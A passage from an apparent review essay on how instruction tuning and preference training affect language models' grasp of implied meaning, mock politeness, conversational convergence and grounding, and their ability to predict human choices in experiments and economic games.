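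GPT-4.1 also labelled each winning explanation with its main strength. The most common was insight into the speaker's goal. Sensitivity to roles, relationships and politeness, the strength most relevant to polite speech, became more common among the winners after DPO. This finding is less certain than the win rates because the reported checks against human raters cover the scores and choices but not these labels.

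### Better understanding or better explanations?

Yu and colleagues conclude that models gain a real understanding of speakers' intentions in pretraining, and that SFT and DPO then improve it. But the task requires a clear paragraph on why someone would say something, and tuned models have been trained extensively to write such paragraphs. Their training data also includes many answers from commercial models, and a commercial model, GPT-4o, wrote the reference explanations here. A tuned model could therefore do better than the base model because its explanation is more like GPT-4o's, even if it understood the brother no better.

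The scores are also generous, so an average of 6 is less impressive than it sounds. In one item, Callie arrives two hours late for dinner and Jason says he is glad she could "fit us into your busy schedule". She answers that it is a good thing she is "fashionably late". OLMo 2 7B's base model explained this as an expression of gratitude, missing the sarcasm and the joke that deflects it. It still got 5 out of 10 for mentioning a humorous tone.

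A response can also get full marks without identifying irony. In another item, a teacher says "This one is really sharp" about a girl who has just failed to impress in an entrance examination, and the model has to explain the reply "I think she will fit right in with some guidance." The base version of Llama 3.1 70B described the reply as optimistic and supportive, as the reference answer did, and scored 10. Neither answer mentions that the teacher was probably being sarcastic.

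GPT-4.1 was instructed to ignore format, which favours the base models. The averages also leave out answers that it judged to be nonsense, which are more common from base models, so the real gap may be even larger than the scores show.

Human raters mostly agreed with GPT-4.1. Two trained annotators scored 150 explanations and compared 150 pairs. The correlation between their scores and GPT-4.1's was about 0.85 for base and SFT models and 0.65 for DPO models. On the pairs, agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.56 when comparing base with SFT models and 0.67 when comparing base with DPO models. If both judges preferred the SFT model 70 per cent of the time, a kappa of 0.56 would mean they agreed on about 82 per cent of pairs, compared with 58 per cent by chance.

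This is good evidence that people also find the DPO models' explanations better, since errors by GPT-4.1 could not plausibly produce wins of 80 to 90 per cent. But the annotators judged the same written explanations, so if two models interpreted a speaker equally well, the annotators too would favour the one that wrote better. To separate understanding from writing skill, researchers would have to test the same SFT and DPO models on a task that needs no explanation, such as the older yes-or-no test, with solved examples to show the expected answer format.

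### Choosing an answer instead of writing one

The closest existing substitute is *PUB* (Sravanthi, Doshi and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with 14 multiple-choice tasks and 28,000 questions. Ten of the tasks concern implied meaning, including indirect answers, sarcasm and figurative speech. The models tested included the base and chat versions of Llama 2 at three sizes. *PUB* reports each model's best result from several set-ups, with and without examples, and with the answers either labelled by letter or scored by their probability. This keeps base models from losing points just because one format suits them badly.

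The chat versions did slightly better on most tasks. Tuning clearly helped the smaller models, but the large base models performed about as well as their chat versions. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the DPO model's advantage over its base model was no smaller at 70 billion parameters (89 per cent) than at 8 billion (84 per cent). We would expect this contrast if large base models understand roughly as much as tuned ones but explain it less well.

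The argument isn't conclusive, because the two studies used different generations of Llama, post-training by different organisations, and different questions. The Cohere pair also had a ten-point gap at 52 billion parameters, on a test that required no explanation, but its base model is older, and Yu and colleagues' rerun shows how much base models have improved since then.

PUB also compares T5 with Flan-T5, a version that Google tuned on a large collection of tasks written as instructions. Flan-T5 scored far higher than T5 and came close to human scores on many tasks. However, T5 was at a disadvantage because its pretraining consisted largely of filling gaps in text, which is poor preparation for answering questions. Flan-T5's success on PUB may also owe more to practice on similar tasks than to a general gain in understanding, since it scored only about 61 per cent on Ruis and colleagues'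 test.

Even the larger models did not judge tone reliably. In one task, a speaker agrees with a statement and then adds a figure of speech, and the model decides whether the agreement is sincere. When someone described a book as a quick, entertaining read and the other person answered that it was "a fun little jog", the 70B base model classified the reply as sarcastic. On average, the larger models did 13 points worse at recognising sarcasm than at recognising agreement in similar exchanges, while people did equally well at both. A misleading hint about a figure of speech also lowered the models' scores by some 20 points or more but hardly affected people's. The models seem to have relied partly on overlapping words.

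### Insults in polite words

Sarcasm is harder to recognise when a remark follows every rule of courtesy. In the Chinese television drama *Empresses in the Palace*, a consort congratulates a rival on being blessed with a pregnancy after only a few days. Everyone present knows that the emperor has hardly visited the rival, so the remark implies that he may not be the father. The empress understands the insinuation, but another consort takes the remark as praise. Linguists call this kind of sarcasm mock politeness.

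*Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (Kang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 1,592 questions from the series, with answers based on 47 hours of a commentator's close readings. GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score. It correctly classified remarks as sincere, mock-polite or openly rude about 90 per cent of the time, but scored only 58 per cent at describing how each listener would react. These figures measure agreement with an expert who has studied the series line by line, and ordinary viewers might also fall well short of full agreement.

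Kang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B further on 338 worked examples. They call the starting model "Base", but it appears to be Alibaba's released assistant with its reasoning mode switched off. They tested each version on multiple-choice questions from other episodes.

| Further training | Correct |
|---|---|
| None (average of 62 repeated tests) | 38.6% |
| Worked examples with shuffled content | 40.8% |
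| Worked examples with the reasoning blanked out | 56.9% and 55.6% in two runs |
| Complete worked examples | 62.0% and 61.1% in two runs |
| Complete worked examples, then DPO | 53.7% |

Shuffled content barely helped, so learning the format did little by itself. Most of the improvement seems to come from seeing correct answers, and the commentator's reasoning added about five more points. DPO then made the model worse, although it helped every model in Yu and colleagues' experiment. The two experiments used different preference pairs and asked the models for different kinds of answer.

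A longer training recipe that alternated reinforcement learning with more of the worked examples raised Qwen3-8B's score on the public multiple-choice questions from 37 to 67 per cent. Its score for describing listeners' reactions in its own words stayed at 27 per cent. So a model can become much better at picking the right reading without becoming better at describing how people will take a remark. Some of the improvement carried over to Chinese and English sarcasm tests, where scores rose by about three to five points.

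In *The Mask of Civility*, Zhang, Xiang and Liu (2026) tested six tuned models on a smaller set of 100 Chinese exchanges. Without examples, the models classified 72 to 86 per cent correctly. The researchers examined the errors of one model, Kimi K2, and found that it sometimes mistook mock politeness for real politeness. Adding a definition of mock politeness to the prompt improved the scores of three of the six models by up to seven points, but with only 100 items such changes could easily be chance. In Kang and colleagues' larger test, a definition lowered the scores of all three models that received one, by 5 to 16 points.

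### Reading too much into a question

Models also make the opposite mistake of reading a friendly remark as hostile. In *DRInQ*, Arai and Ren (2026) kept a question fixed and changed the situation. "Don't you feel cold?" can be a request to close the window if a timid guest asks it, or an offer to turn on the heating if the host does. In one item, an older sibling asks a younger one who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but a model chose the interpretation "You clearly can't handle that by yourself."

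OpenAI's o3, the best of 12 tuned models, was right on 67 per cent of the 400 hardest items, compared with 88 per cent for people. The way Arai and Ren selected the items exaggerates this gap. They kept only questions on which at least four of five annotators agreed, then picked many of the hard ones because a model's answer differed from the annotators'. Still, the error with the groceries would matter in an assistant, because it turns an act of positive politeness into an insult.

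Post-training might cause this suspicion or reduce it, since it trains a model to look for a user's unstated needs but also to be charitable. None of these three studies from 2026 includes a pretrained-only model, so they don't show which happens.

### When people disagree about the meaning

All these tests depend on a remark having one correct reading. For *CEI* (Chun, Sussman and colleagues, 2026), three trained annotators judged what the speaker feels in 300 scenes involving sarcasm, strained politeness and passive aggression. In one, a sibling goes out just before dinner yet again, and the speaker says, "I can make dinner again, don't worry about me." One annotator chose sadness, one surprise and one joy. Agreement beyond chance was only 0.06 to 0.25, depending on the type of scene.

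Yu and colleagues avoided such cases by discarding every pair on which their three checkers disagreed. That makes the scoring fairer but removes much of what is difficult about indirect speech. It also means the test can't measure human-likeness in the strict sense, where a model's readings should vary as people's do. Chun and colleagues released each annotator's answers, so a researcher could compare the spread of a base model's readings with that of its tuned version. However, three people per scene give only a rough idea of the human spread.

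## Adapting to the other speaker

People fit their replies to the person they are talking to. If Bob asks a long, careful question about his poem, "nice" is a cold answer, even though it is praise. Speakers' replies tend to become more alike in length, wording and grammar, which linguists call convergence. Speakers also check that they have understood each other before moving on, which linguists call grounding.

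Convergence is mostly unconscious, but it depends on the social relationship between the speakers. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Echoes of Power*, studied function words, such as articles, prepositions and pronouns, in about 240,000 exchanges between Wikipedia editors and 50,000 between lawyers and justices of the U.S. Supreme Court. People with less power echoed their partners more, and people at all levels echoed powerful partners more than powerless ones. People also echoed more when they needed to convince someone who disagreed with them. Power, the $P$ in Brown and Levinson's formula, therefore seems to affect function words, which people rarely choose deliberately, as well as hedges and apologies. This suggests that an assistant trained to please its users might echo them more than a person would.

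### A model's turn in place of a human one

*Do language models accommodate their users?* (Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth, 2025) tests this by replacing one speaker's turns in existing dialogues with turns written by a model. In one dialogue, a hotel employee asks when to bring breakfast. The guest in the original answers "About seven thirty" and moves on to something else, while the base version of Llama 3 3B answers "At 7:30 AM." Both replies answer the same question, so a difference between them can't come from the topic or the other speaker.

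The study used eight matched pairs, four from Google's Gemma 3 family (1 to 27 billion parameters) and four from Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion). Each model read the first five turns of a dialogue, then wrote the sixth and every second turn after that. The dialogues were 707 everyday conversations from DailyDialog (a collection for learners of English), 1,000 conversations from film scripts, and 1,000 interviews from the American radio network NPR. As a lower baseline, the researchers also compared each turn with a random one from the same collection.

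They measured convergence in four ways. Two are simple overlaps with the previous turn: the share of words in the reply that are new, and the percentage of proper nouns that the two turns share. The other two, for length and for function words, use the formula

$$\text{match} = 1 - \frac{|a-b|}{a+b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the values for the reply and the previous turn. If articles make up 10 per cent of the words in one turn and 5 per cent in the other, the match is 1 − 5/15, or 0.67. The table gives the lowest and highest result among the eight base models and among the eight tuned ones.

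| Measure | Dialogues | Random turn | People | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New words (lower = more convergence) | Everyday | 79% | 76% | 66–69% | 70–76% |
| | Film | 79% | 76% | 64–68% | 67–73% |
| | Radio | 59% | 59% | 44–52% | 57–68% |
| Function-word match | Everyday | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.57–0.58 | 0.49–0.57 |
| | Film | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.58–0.59 | 0.47–0.56 |
| | Radio | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.52–0.53 | 0.52–0.54 |
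| Shared names | Everyday | 0.1% | 1.5% | 1.4–2.2% | 3.7–6.7% |
| | Film | 0% | 2.7% | 2.8–3.9% | 5.6–10.2% |
| | Radio | 1.0% | 25.8% | 10.6–14.5% | 15.2–26.7% |

Every base model reused more of its partner's words than people did. Tuning reduced this in all 24 comparisons (eight pairs in three collections) and brought the model closer to people in 21 of them. The exceptions are the three larger Gemma models in radio interviews, which went from using fewer new words than people to using too many. Function-word matching followed the same pattern in everyday and film dialogues, where tuning brought the model closer to people in 14 of 16 cases. Both exceptions are Gemma 27B, which after tuning matched its partner less than people did.

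In everyday and film dialogues, every tuned model repeated its partner's names more than people did, often two to four times as much, while the base models were close to the human rate. Blevins and colleagues describe this as over-adaptation. In radio interviews, however, people shared about a quarter of the names, and the tuned Llamas shared about as many, while the base models shared only about half as many. Tuning seems to make models repeat names more in all of these settings, which is excessive in casual talk but close to what people do in interviews.

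The length results are hard to use because the published scores for radio interviews are identical to those for film dialogues, and Llama 70B has the same scores before and after tuning.

### What counts as a match

Some of the base models' convergence comes from words they leave out. After a customer says "I will take ten", the human florist offers to add "some baby's breath", while the base Llama 70B asks "Do you want them delivered?" "Some" is a quantifier and the customer used none, so the base model matches the customer better than the florist does. The base Llama used quantifiers less than people did, whether or not the previous turn contained one. Since only 27 per cent of human turns contain a quantifier, leaving them out usually produces a match.

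Tuned Gemma models show the reverse. When a shop assistant points out where the medicine is, the base Gemma 27B replies "Thank you." Its tuned version replies "Great. And how much is a bottle of 200?" The extra conjunction lowers the match, but the reply shows interest and keeps the conversation going. A lower convergence score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the speaker is less attentive.

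Blevins and colleagues attribute the base models' echoing to pretraining. Many documents have a single author and a consistent style, so a model that predicts text well learns to continue in the style it has just read. They suggest that instruction tuning instead encourages a model to add new information. Neither explanation involves a wish to be liked, so a tuned model can reach the human level of convergence for different reasons than a person would.

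People's turns resemble their own earlier turns more than their partner's. On most measures, the models' turns also resembled those of the speaker they had replaced more than the partner's. Simply copying the latest text would not explain this result, so the models evidently distinguished the style of the speaker they had replaced from the partner's.

The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.4, which may exaggerate the base models' echoing because it favours a model's most likely words, and words already used in a conversation tend to be likely. All the dialogues are also scripted, edited or constrained, and none has a user making a request to an assistant.

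### Grammar in the same dialogues

Eberstadt (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, analysed the grammar of the same models' replies in DailyDialog and at first appeared to find the opposite. A parser broke each turn down into rules, such as "a sentence consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase", and Eberstadt checked whether each rule in the previous turn also occurred in the reply. Averaged over the eight pairs, the base models' replies contained about 16 per cent of the previous turn's rules and the tuned models' about 22 per cent. The rate was higher after tuning in every pair.

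Tuning made models less like people in how much they overlapped. All eight tuned models overlapped more than people did at the same 1,901 points in the dialogues. Four base models overlapped slightly more than people, and the other four could not be distinguished from people.

But a longer reply has more chances to contain any given rule. Suppose someone says "The reader reviewed the paper." Leaving punctuation aside, this sentence uses three rules:

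- A sentence is a noun phrase plus a verb phrase.
- A noun phrase is an article plus a noun.
- A verb phrase is a past-tense verb plus a noun phrase.

The reply "The paper?" contains only the second of the three rules in the previous turn. The reply "The reader liked the paper, and she wants you to send it to the journal by Friday" contains all three and five others, such as the rule for joining two sentences with "and". The long reply therefore has three times the overlap, even though five of its eight rules did not come from the previous turn and the short reply's only rule did.

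Eberstadt therefore repeated the comparison, controlling for the number of different rules in the reply. The table gives odds ratios, and a value above 1 means the first group reuses rules more than the second. The ranges cover the eight models in each group.

| Comparison | Replies as written | Same amount of grammar in the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned models against base models | 1.56 | 0.60 |
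| Base models against people | 0.97 to 1.27 | 1.98 to 2.51 |
| Tuned models against people | 1.49 to 2.22 | 0.92 to 1.69 |

With this adjustment, the order reverses. All base models reuse their partner's grammar much more than people do. Five tuned models also reuse it more than people do, but by less than their base versions, and the other three (Gemma 4B, 12B and 27B) do not differ detectably from people. This agrees with what Blevins and colleagues found for words, using the share of new words, a measure that already allows for some of the difference in length.

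A comparison with unrelated turns is consistent with this. Tuned models' replies overlap more than base models' even with a random turn from another conversation, which the models cannot be echoing. The odds of overlap are higher with the turn a reply answers than with a random one, by a factor of about 3.2 for base models and 2.4 for tuned ones.

The unadjusted result better reflects a user's experience, because users read the whole reply and meet more familiar constructions in a tuned model's answer, whatever the cause. The adjusted figures are a better measure of whether a model tends to copy its partner, but they are still imperfect. Tuning makes replies longer, so comparing replies of equal length means comparing a tuned model's shorter replies with a base model's longer ones. When the comparison was limited to reply lengths that both models of a pair commonly produce, the odds ratio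 between tuned and base models was 0.66 instead of 0.60, but this kept only a third of the tuned Gemma 27B's replies. The models also had to stop after 40 tokens, unlike the people.

Tuning also made replies closer in meaning to the previous turn in all eight pairs, and all 16 models stayed closer than people did. Eberstadt suggests that raters may reward this responsiveness, since people tend to like those who resemble them, but the study has no preference data to test this.

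### ChatGPT and its users

Real conversations with an assistant show much more echoing. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, took up to 5,000 conversations in each of eight languages from WildChat, a public collection of exchanges with the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions of ChatGPT. The score is the chance that a reply contains a kind of word when the previous turn contained it, minus the chance that any reply contains it. A score of 0.1 means that the partner's use of a word makes it ten percentage points more likely in the reply. These are the English results:

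| Speaker | Function words | Common nouns |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, replying to users | 0.068 | 0.442 |
| Users, replying to ChatGPT | 0.035 | 0.141 |
| People in everyday dialogues | 0.036 | 0.132 |
| People in technical-support chats | 0.020 to 0.022 | 0.103 to 0.104 |

Users adapted to ChatGPT about as much as people adapt to each other, and ChatGPT adapted to users two to three times as much. ChatGPT adapted more than users did in all eight languages. Among function words, the gap was largest for negations such as "not", where ChatGPT scored 0.213 and users scored 0.081.

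Length may again partly explain the echoing. Judging by the size of the collections, WildChat's exchanges are more than ten times as long as those in the human dialogues. A 300-word answer to a question about a story will almost certainly contain the word "story", whereas a friend answering in one line can say "it". Blevins did not adjust for length and could not compare ChatGPT with its base model, so the study does not show whether post-training increased or reduced the echoing.

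### Making sure of being understood

Grounding means establishing understanding, which echoing does not require. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, counted three ways to do this. A *clarifying question* checks what the other person meant, as when a student says she is the leader of her class and the teacher asks, "Oh, like a head girl?" An *acknowledgement* such as "I see" signals understanding, and a *follow-up question* asks for more. Putting "OK" in front of a question can show which kind it is. A follow-up question still sounds natural, as in "OK, are you happy about the new job?", while a clarifying question sounds awkward, as in "OK, do you mean your boss?"

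Like the convergence studies, this study put a model in the place of a person, who was a teacher, a persuader or someone giving emotional support. It used 100 conversations of each type, and GPT-4 labelled the replies. On average, GPT-3.5 used these acts 77.5 per cent less often than people did. In the emotional support conversations, people asked follow-up questions in 28 per cent of their turns and clarifying questions in 3 per cent, while GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions in 11 per cent and never asked a clarifying question.

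To find the cause, the researchers examined versions of Llama 7B that others had trained on human preferences. The table shows how often each version used an act in the emotional-support conversations. The figure in brackets is the agreement (Cohen's kappa) between that version and the original supporter about *when* to use the act. For people, it is the agreement between two counsellors who each wrote the next turn for the same conversation.

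| Act | People | Base | SFT | SFT, then DPO | SFT, then PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up question | 27.9% (0.36) | 15.6% (0.18) | 15.2% (0.19) | 11.2% (0.12) | 12.1% (0.13) |
| Acknowledgement | 12.9% (0.30) | 15.3% (0.23) | 16.7% (0.29) | 16.1% (0.18) | 14.1% (0.20) |
| Clarifying question | 3.1% (0.48) | 3.0% (0.14) | 2.2% (0.14) | 2.1% (0.05) | 2.6% (0.07) |

Shaikh and colleagues conclude that SFT does not improve grounding and that preference training erodes it. Agreement falls after both DPO and PPO for all three acts, which supports this conclusion. The frequencies support it less clearly, because only follow-up questions become markedly rarer. The base model already asked far fewer of these than people did, and about three quarters of the final gap existed before any post-training.

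The researchers also trained Mistral 7B themselves and saved ten copies during each stage. Agreement with people showed no trend during SFT but fell steadily during DPO, with correlations between −0.70 and −0.89 for the three acts. Here too, frequency and timing changed differently. The final DPO model acknowledged the other person in 19 per cent of its turns, up from 12 per cent after SFT and above the human 13 per cent, but it more often did so when the human supporter had not. Each agreement figure is uncertain by at least 0.07 either way, so no single drop is convincing, but the same decline appeared in two models with different preference data, which is better evidence.

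One likely cause is the preference data. In UltraFeedback, the synthetic preference dataset used for Mistral, 13.8 per cent of the preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.4 per cent of the rejected ones. Someone judging a single reply can see that a question delays the answer, but not how much it would have improved the next one.

Prompt instructions did not fix the timing of GPT-3.5's questions. When it was told to ask questions and acknowledge feelings without overdoing it, follow-up questions rose from 11 to 42 per cent of turns, well above the human rate. Its agreement with humans on when to ask them rose only from 0.12 to 0.26, and the timing of its few clarifying questions matched human timing no better than chance.

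Acknowledgements made up only about 1 per cent of GPT-3.5's turns, yet Cheng and colleagues found that models comfort users far more than people do. Much of this apparent conflict arises because a turn counted as an acknowledgement only if it did nothing else. When a seeker's friends are upset that she is leaving for a new job, GPT-3.5 says it understands why she feels down and goes straight on to advice, so its turn does not count. The human supporter also expresses sympathy, saying "Ah, that can be awkward", but then gives her room to say more by asking whether she is happy about the job.

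### Grounding in later assistants

Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, compared chatbot logs from WildChat and Microsoft's Bing Chat with conversations in which a person played the assistant. They defined acknowledgement more broadly and found that the chatbots overused it. The chatbots gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45 per cent of their turns, and the human assistants did so in 5 per cent. Users corrected the chatbots in 18 per cent of their turns and the human assistants in 3 per cent.

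The study's headline result, that models clarify a third as often as people, comes from comparing chatbots (2 per cent of turns) with their own users (6 per cent). But the people who played the assistant also clarified in only 2 per cent of their turns. The contrast in follow-up questions is stronger, since users asked about 16 times as many as the chatbots did but only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants. Even this comparison is rough, because the tasks differed between the collections.

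The researchers then built a test from 1,740 real first messages. When a follow-up or clarifying question was supposed to be the right response, models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked one about 2 per cent of the time. Some of those cases are debatable, such as "What causes tailbone pain?", which a list of causes would answer reasonably well. A model chose the cases by predicting the user's next move from the first message, and its predictions were only moderately better than chance (0.61, where 0.5 is chance).

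People don't always ask for clarification when a sentence is ambiguous. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) examined a task in which one person tells another, the builder, how to place coloured blocks. Builders mostly asked about the goal, such as which way the blocks should face, and rarely about unclear wording. They also interrupted with guesses like "repeat here?" when they thought they had spotted a pattern. None of the models tested made such guesses. Some of the models' other questions were sensible, but wordier than people's.

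In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) gave 25 assistants requests that lacked crucial information and scored them on whether they asked for it. This was one of six tests of how well assistants support people's control over their own lives. Across the six tests, support was low to moderate and varied substantially between developers. Neither greater capability nor training to follow instructions consistently produced it.

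Preference training can also reward useful questions. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) describes an approach in which annotators answer the model's question, see its final response, and prefer the question only if it led to a better result than answering at once. A tie goes to the direct answer, so the model does not learn to ask needlessly. This changes what the preference data rewards but not the training method.

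Better grounding and more human-like convergence may also lead users to trust a model too much. *Is That Clear?* (2026) points out that users who have answered a clarifying question may feel better understood and put less effort into checking the answer, even when it contains errors. Blevins and colleagues have a similar concern about convergence, since users may trust a model's answers more than they should if it adapts to them as a person would.

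## Predicting what people do in experiments and games

Models are easier to compare with people in psychology experiments than in conversation, where a reply can resemble a person's in one respect and differ in another. In an experiment, each participant makes a series of recorded choices, and a researcher can check the probability a model assigned to each one. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) did this in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, using 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people, far more data than any study of politeness has.

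The Psych-201 dataset consists of written transcripts, each covering one person's whole session. In one experiment, participants see words such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and press one key if the word exists in English and another if it doesn't. The model receives the instructions and everything the participant has done so far, then assigns a probability to the next key press. Its score is the negative log-likelihood of what the person did, so lower is better.

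The researchers tested models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, and nearly every base model predicted people's behaviour better than its tuned versions did. They report the gap as Cohen's $d$, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores. The average $d$ was 0.11 for instruction tuning, 0.14 for training in step-by-step reasoning and 0.07 for training with images. These effects are small. If the scores followed a bell curve, a $d$ of 0.11 would mean that a random score from the tuned model was worse than one from the base model 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no difference.

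In Alibaba's models, the gap between base and instruction-tuned versions grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models got better at predicting people. The growth is more surprising because Alibaba has long mixed instructions into its pretraining data, which should make base and tuned models more alike. However, this evidence comes from only one company, and the comparison can't show which change in post-training is responsible.

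Telling the models about the participant barely improved their predictions. Binz and colleagues put details such as age, nationality, education and questionnaire scores before the transcript, and the effect ranged from −0.02 to 0.02.

### How much of the data concerns social language

Psycholinguistics, the experimental study of how people process language, is one of the two domains where post-training most weakened models' ability to predict human behavior. The average effect was 0.18 in psycholinguistics, 0.12 in reasoning and 0.06 in economic games, according to The Decoder's news report on the study, *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*. Binz and colleagues suggest that a base model is above all a model of human language, so training it for any other purpose harms its performance most on language tasks.

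Very little of the data behind the 0.18 concerns polite speech. The study list classes 16 of the 111 additions to an earlier collection, Psych-101, as psycholinguistics. Most of the 16 concern word recognition, word association, grammar and similar topics. Only about seven deal with pragmatics or with how people use and interpret particular words, and none is labelled as a study of politeness. The 160 experiments in Psych-101 are largely about learning and decision-making.

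Two of the seven are fairly close to the subject. One is about how people interpret negated adjectives such as "not unreasonable", which work much like "wasn't terrible". The other is the pragmatics test from which Yu and colleagues took some of the situations for ALTPRAG. The 0.18 might still come mostly from words like "bunkpunk". Binz and colleagues have released their data and code, so anyone could check this by calculating the effect of post-training for these seven studies alone.

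### Sharper answers or different ones

Tuned models tend to concentrate their probability on one answer, which can lower their log-likelihood even when people favour the same answer. This sharpening alone would not change which answer is most likely, but Binz and colleagues found that tuned models were also less accurate than base models at picking people's actual choice in experiments with a fixed set of options. Post-training had therefore also changed which answer the models gave the highest probability.

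The check shows that sharpening is not the only cause, but it doesn't show how much sharpening contributes. Fitting each model's temperature to the human data and then comparing the likelihoods again would measure that. Any remaining gap would be due to different expectations.

The prompt format doesn't explain the result either, though continuing a plain-text transcript might suit a base model better. Putting the transcript in the tuned models' own chat format made their predictions worse, most of all for Qwen3. The main results therefore use plain text, which gave the tuned models their best scores.

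### Centaur: training on human choices

Further training can also make a model more like people. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built Centaur by training the base version of Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, which contains about 10.7 million choices by 60,000 people. The loss counted only the tokens that recorded a person's choice, so the model learned to predict the participants' choices and not the instructions. The training added parameters equal to 0.15 per cent of the original model's and took about five days on one graphics processor.

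Centaur's average negative log-likelihood on participants it had not seen was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the base model. This means the typical probability it gave to a person's actual choice was about 64 per cent, up from 56 per cent for the base model. Centaur also predicted people better than specialised psychological models in all but one experiment. The improvement averaged 0.28 (standard error 0.10) on tasks in Psych-201 that it had never seen. That is more than twice the average loss from instruction tuning, though the two figures cover different experiments.

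Centaur's training used the same next-token loss as pretraining and SFT. An assistant's SFT data contains answers that somebody considered good, while Psych-101 contains whatever participants chose, including their mistakes. The comparison suggests that the choice of examples matters more than training a base model further.

However, predicting someone's next choice is easier than behaving like them. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a task in which one of two options pays off more often until the odds reverse without warning. A model that always repeats the participant's last choice will be right on most turns and wrong only when the participant switches, but it would never switch if it played by itself.

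When Centaur had to build on its own earlier choices, it adapted only weakly to the reversal, and in some runs it kept choosing the losing option to the end. An ordinary Llama 3.1 70B predicted the choices less well but adapted more realistically. This task used a simple learning model for comparison, not human players, but Centaur also diverged from real participants in two other tasks. A model might therefore predict well how polite Ann's twelfth comment will be from her first eleven, but still imitate her poorly when it has to continue from comments it wrote itself.

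### Base models in repeated games

Players in economic games have to deal with each other, sometimes in words, which brings these games closer to conversation than key presses are. Shapira and colleagues used 10,050 human decisions from four kinds of game:

- In *bargaining* (1,788 decisions), two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money that loses value with every round.
- In *persuasion* (3,180), a seller recommends products of good or bad quality to a buyer over 20 rounds, and profits from every sale.
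- In *negotiation* (1,182), a buyer and a seller exchange price offers.
- In *repeated matrix games* (3,900), two players choose at the same time, ten times in a row. One of these games is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate.

All the human players faced a language model. Those in the matrix games knew this was possible, while the others saw only a name such as "Alice".

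For every decision, each model gave a probability that the person would accept, buy or cooperate. The researchers correlated these probabilities with the actual decisions. In each comparison between a base model and its tuned version, the model with the higher correlation won. They repeated this for the opening rounds alone and for two other datasets, one of games played only once and one of choices between lotteries.

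| Decisions to predict | Base model wins | Tuned model wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| Bargaining, first round only | 32 | 61 |
| Persuasion, first round only | 23 | 30 |
| Negotiation, first round only | 33 | 39 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models won 213 of the 235 comparisons (91 per cent) in the repeated games. The 120 pairs and four games gave 480 possible comparisons, but the researchers dropped those in which neither model reached a correlation of 0.3 or either model gave too little probability to the permitted answers. With all 480 included, base models win 380 (79 per cent), a smaller but still clear advantage.

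In bargaining, persuasion and negotiation, no model's predictions reached a correlation of 0.5 with people's decisions, so even the best model accounted for less than a quarter of the variation. Many tuned models had almost no predictive value, and some had negative correlations. In bargaining, Llama 3.1 70B's correlation fell from 0.39 before tuning to −0.27 after it, which means the tuned model tended to predict acceptance where people refused.

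The prompt format explains only part of the base models' advantage. With each model in its usual format, base models won 9.7 times as often as tuned ones. The ratio fell to 5.0 when both read plain text and to 5.3 when both read the chat format, which the researchers assumed was new to the base models. The instructions mattered even less. When the prompt explicitly asked for a prediction of what a participant had decided, base models won 105 of 108 comparisons in bargaining and negotiation, so the tuned models were not simply reporting what they would do themselves.

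Psych-201 includes both the repeated matrix games that Shapira and colleagues used, where base models predict people better, and the one-shot games, where tuned models do. Averaging over both would give a modest effect, so the small average effect for economic games in Psych-201 need not conflict with these results. The disagreement about lotteries probably comes from the measures. Binz and colleagues found that post-training made predictions worse in every domain, including risky choices, but their likelihood score penalises overconfidence, while the correlation used for the lotteries is largely unaffected by it.

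### What people approve of and what they do

Shapira and colleagues attribute the pattern to what preference training rewards. Raters favour answers that are cooperative, fair and socially appropriate, so a tuned model learns to predict behaviour that people approve of. In a single round, people often behave roughly as the theory prescribes. As a game goes on, they bluff, retaliate and reward loyalty, and the tuned model predicts their choices less accurately than the base model does. The mathematics of preference training is consistent with this explanation, because its optimal solution makes low-scoring answers rarer than they were in the reference model.

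The tuned models won some comparisons, which they should not have done if post-training had simply damaged their knowledge of people. For the one-shot games, the researchers also calculated the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own. Human choices followed it fairly closely (a correlation of 0.62), and the tuned models' predictions were closer to it than the base models' (0.41 against 0.28).

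But in this evidence, "approved" could mean either what textbooks call rational or what raters would call cooperative or fair. The two differ in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where the textbook choice is the Nash equilibrium, in which both players betray each other. Tuned models also won 57 of 71 comparisons on games of this type. There they seem to have learned the standard analysis of well-known games, a possibility that Shapira and colleagues raise.

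The base models' advantage may also come more from the record of earlier rounds than from bluffing and revenge. Base models reuse their partner's words and grammar more than people do, and a tendency to continue patterns would help them predict the next choice of a buyer who has trusted the seller five times in a row. In a first round there is no pattern to continue. The same tendency would help in Psych-201, where each transcript contains the participant's own earlier responses.

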